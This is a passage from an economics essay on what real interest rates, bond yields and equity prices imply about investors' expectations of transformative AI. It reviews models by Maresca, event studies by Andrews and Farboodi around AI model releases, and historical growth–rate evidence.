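In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) estimate that the marginal utility of an inflation-adjusted dollar rose by 0.1% a year in the US between 1940 and 2024. With σ at 1 and consumption growing about 2% a year, it should have fallen by 2% a year. They calculate the change in marginal utility by subtracting the interest rate from ρ, so although the estimate seems to strongly support the new-goods argument, it cannot independently explain why interest rates are low. It also depends heavily on the 1940s, when the Federal Reserve held down yields to help finance the war. Their figures imply a fall of about 0.6% a year since 1950. The choice of interest rate affects the estimate even more. Trammell and Jones add one percentage point to the Treasury bill rate, and adding four would turn the average rise since 1940 into a fall of almost 3% a year.

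Trammell was more cautious than Decker. He thought that new goods had historically slowed the fall in marginal utility without reversing it, and that most investors who expected AI to make them richer would also expect an extra dollar to matter less. In his view, the argument means that no one can infer beliefs about AGI directly from interest rates, but low rates are still evidence that most investors do not expect it soon. Decker answered that AGI might lengthen lives far beyond what money can buy today. Trammell agreed that this could raise the value of a dollar, depending on what the extra years cost, how much more a second added century costs than the first, and how much people discount years so far away.

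## What later models and market prices show

The economist Caleb Maresca has modeled the saving objection twice, with opposite results. In his 2025 model, people save heavily to own AI, and interest rates rise further than the 2023 post predicts. In his 2026 model, which differs mainly in who owns the capital, growth speeds up and the safe rate falls almost to zero.

### A race to own AI

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, starts from the same worry as sapphire's comment, that what people own when AI arrives will settle their position. All households begin with equal wealth. When transformative AI arrives, it takes over every job, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. The total amount of labor stays the same, but its wages now go to whoever controls the AI, and each household's share depends on how much capital it has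 at that moment:

share of AI labor = (own capital ÷ average capital)^λ

Maresca scales the shares so that they add up to the total. λ (lambda) measures how much a household's share depends on its wealth. At zero, everyone gets the same share, and the model is equivalent to Chow and colleagues' model without the risk of extinction. At 1, the main case, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labor. At much higher values, the richest households get nearly all of the AI labor.

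Capital therefore has two attractions. Firms pay rent for it, and it may bring a larger share of AI labor. A bond only pays interest, so people will lend only if the interest makes up for the share they are giving up. In simplified form,

bond rate = rental rate + p × (λ/k) × W

where p is the chance that AI arrives next year, k is a household's capital, and W is the present value of all the wages that an average share of AI labor will earn. W is enormous. With σ at 1, wages grow by 30% a year while the benefit of each extra dollar falls at the same pace, so wages in the distant future count almost as much as wages next year. With impatience of 1%, W comes to roughly a century's wages, and even a 2% chance of AI next year puts about two years' wages at stake.

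For the arrival date, Maresca uses Cotra's forecasts and those of Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions and gives more weight to the next few years. The model's interest rates in the first year are:

| Forecast | Race for AI labor? | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | No (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | Yes (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | No (λ = 0) | 3.07% | 5.66% |
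| Metaculus | Yes (λ = 1) | 16.34% | 12.47% |

Raising λ to 4 adds no more than three points to any of these rates.

The people in this model do what the saving objection predicts. They start by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces, whereas without the race they would run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years. By the model's formulas, this saving expands the capital stock by about 9% in the first year, which lowers the rental return on capital from 2.8% to 2.6%. But the bond rate rises, because nobody will lend at 3% when the same money could buy a larger share of AI labor. Since every household saves equally, none ends up with a larger share than the others. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma, where each person's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off.

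Maresca concedes that saving 80% is extreme and expects real households to respond less. The direction of the effect depends instead on the assumption that only capital counts towards the share. If the rich got their share through political influence, Treasury bonds might serve them just as well as capital. Bonds would then carry the same premium as capital, the two returns would be equal, and the race would push both down. But leaving bonds out is reasonable when modelling people who specifically want to own AI.

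### Households that miss the boom

In the main scenarios of Maresca's second paper, the one Marginal Revolution featured in 2026, growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe rate falls to near zero, and the equity premium grows from 6% to over 20%. Households in this model differ from one another. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) explain in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that AI can shift wealth towards people who invest in risky assets. The households that determine the price of safe bonds may own few such assets and depend on their wages, so their spending could fall while total spending rises. Like the worker in the two-person example, they would want to save for a poorer future even at a very low return.

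In the 2025 model nobody can be left out of the boom, because every household owns an average amount of capital and so gets an average share of the gains. In the newer model, the safe rate falls because some people are left out and cannot insure themselves against it. The newer model therefore supports the prediction that rates can stay low, but the people whose saving keeps them low don't own much AI.

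Growth of 11% is also easier to offset than the post's 30%. With σ at 1, uninsured risk has to lower the safe rate by only nine percentage points, instead of 28.

In this model, long-term bond yields move much less than the safe rate. Yields are slightly lower at every maturity, even if AI spreads very quickly. This undermines the 2023 argument, which depends on yields rising when investors expect AI. If yields barely move, we can't tell from a normal 30-year yield whether investors expect AGI.

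Other researchers have proposed related reasons for low rates. Andrews and Farboodi describe a "savings glut" in which AI enriches households that already save much of their income, as the hedge-fund trader argued on the EA Forum. This could lower rates even if everyone expected to spend more in the future. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which AI agents generated except for its preface, models investors who fear that AI will displace their own consumption but cannot buy into private AI companies. They pay high prices for listed AI shares as insurance, which is close to the original advice to own AI. People accept a low expected return on insurance, so this motive should reduce the premium on AI shares, whereas Maresca's model has an equity premium of over 20%.

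### Growth and interest rates in the past

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real rates on data from before any AI boom. They compared ten-year yields on inflation-linked bonds with professional forecasts of growth over the same ten years. Where forecasters expected GDP to grow one percentage point faster, the real rate was on average 0.6 points higher. In a larger sample of up to 89 countries, they had to estimate real rates by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields, and the difference was only 0.2 points.

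Real rates also rose with expected growth, by an average of about half a point per point of growth across these estimates. If that ratio holds, the Ramsey rule gives a rate of 16% rather than 31% when growth reaches 30%.

High real rates in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada also tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The data cover only a few decades, and the periods overlap. Andrews and Farboodi note that earlier studies, which used short-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a weak or negative relationship. They also note that Chow and colleagues still find a positive one in the June 2026 version of their paper.

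Even in the 2023 version, growth forecasts explained at most 10% of the variation in how real rates changed. Chow and colleagues calculated that the US ten-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 implied growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade, though they warned against taking the result seriously. The same calculation gave 0.7% for Britain, where the real rate was −0.2%.

These data support the Ramsey rule for ordinary growth. They are less useful against the saving objection because they include nothing like a boom in which most people expect their labor to become worthless. In the past, people who expected faster growth could usually expect higher wages too.

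### Bond yields when new AI models come out

If the 2023 argument is right, long-term yields should rise when investors learn that AI is progressing faster than they thought. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested this in *Pricing Transformative AI*, using major releases by five AI labs in 2023 and 2024. US government bond yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around a release and were still lower 15 trading days later.

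Andrews and Farboodi's 2026 paper expands the same study to 30 release dates for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. They measured how yields changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, then repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Yields fell again, including those on inflation-linked bonds. After a correction for the number of different bonds tested, random dates would produce a change this large about 4% of the time. The figure was 8% in a second test that makes weaker assumptions about the timing of releases. With a window of 30 days on either side, the results were no longer statistically significant.

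To separate releases that impressed people from those that disappointed them, Andrews and Farboodi checked whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI had moved earlier or later. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 that seemed to be good news for AI progress, and the 15-day result for those releases would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

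In a simple model without inequality, these falls imply that the average release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or nearly 1.5 points over all 30 releases. It is hard to see why news of faster AI progress would make investors expect so much less growth. Because money would be useless after human extinction or unlimited abundance, the falls could instead mean that each release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of either by about 0.1 percentage points. But that would change the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds in the same proportion, and Andrews and Farboodi found some evidence that the ratio between these prices shifted at longer maturities.

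They suggest Maresca's newer model and the savings glut as possible explanations. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) propose another in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, that faster growth would help the US government service its debts and so make its bonds safer. But the price of insurance against a US government default showed no strong pattern around releases, and corporate bond yields also fell. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, attributes about half of the decline in long-term yields to the term premium, the extra return people want for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. PIMCO thinks AI may increase the demand for safe assets, partly through precautionary saving.

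Andrews and Farboodi also report economist Daniel Björkegren's finding that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. A fear of being left out would produce roughly this pattern if investors expect closed models to concentrate the gains from AI and open ones to spread them.

These results don't establish that bond investors are saving for AGI. More than half of the release dates are in 2025, so many of the windows overlap, which makes it hard to separate the effect of one release from the next. Yields also start falling 10 to 15 days before a release, which could reflect leaks from outsiders with early access but could have other causes. And yields did not rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi think this may be because even those releases, on average, slightly increased the Metaculus probability of human-level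 AI by 2040. The results are stronger evidence against the 2023 argument's prediction than for any one alternative.

### Real rates since 2022

Overall, yields have moved the other way. The US 30-year real rate was 1.6% both at the end of 2022 and in May 2023, according to the Federal Reserve data in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). Halperin put it at 2.75% on 31 March 2026, in his interview with the Mercatus Center, and said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years.

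The rise of a little over one percentage point happens to match what the post's model adds for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, but there are more ordinary explanations. Halperin attributed the increase since the pandemic mainly to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. He thought borrowing for data centers was probably contributing too, and mentioned a bond of about $27 billion issued by Meta. Government deficits could have a similar effect, because the government competes with companies for savings.

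Data-center borrowing is only partly a rival explanation, since companies borrow because they expect AI to be profitable. But it doesn't show that households expect to be rich, which is the belief the 2023 argument is meant to detect. Halperin does not think investors have adopted the view of AI common in San Francisco. He said that 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates, but that growth of 10% or more would raise them a lot, so markets are not confidently predicting such growth within the next five or ten years. In Maresca's newer model, 11% growth leaves long-term yields slightly lower, which is a direct counterexample if the model's assumptions hold.

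### Bonds and shares together

A low yield alone fits several explanations, so it helps to compare what each implies for shares. The equity premium is especially useful because fear of missing the boom should raise it, while the post's two scenarios would not. Extinction, for example, would make bonds and shares equally worthless. The table shows what should happen if investors come to expect transformative AI.

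| Explanation | Safe rate | AI share prices | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone expects to be richer, or dead | Much higher | Unclear | Little change |
| Everyone races to own AI | Higher still | High if AI capital is scarce | Lower, since capital also brings a share of AI labor |
| Many people miss the boom | Near zero, with long-term yields slightly lower | Unclear | Much higher |
| AI shares serve as insurance | Could be lower | High | Lower on AI shares |
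| Savers want influence (σ near zero) | Little change | Very high | Small |

Chen describes the share prices of AI companies as extraordinarily high. The equity premium cannot be observed directly from these prices, because it depends on the return investors expect. Suppose a share pays a dividend of 1% of its price and the safe rate is 2.75%. By the formula P = D/(r − g), where r is the required return and g is dividend growth, an investor who requires a premium of 5% must expect dividends to grow by 6.75% a year. A more fearful investor who requires a premium of 20% would pay the same price if they expected growth of 21.75%. A high share price can therefore occur with a low premium or a very high one, depending on what people believe about future profits.

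Share prices around model releases provide another way to compare the explanations. If investors were competing to own AI or buying it as insurance, good news about AI progress should raise AI share prices. Andrews and Farboodi found that releases had no clear effect on either the S&P 500 index of large US companies or Nvidia, whose chips several of the labs use. But Nvidia's share price is so volatile that a sample of 30 releases could easily miss a moderate effect.
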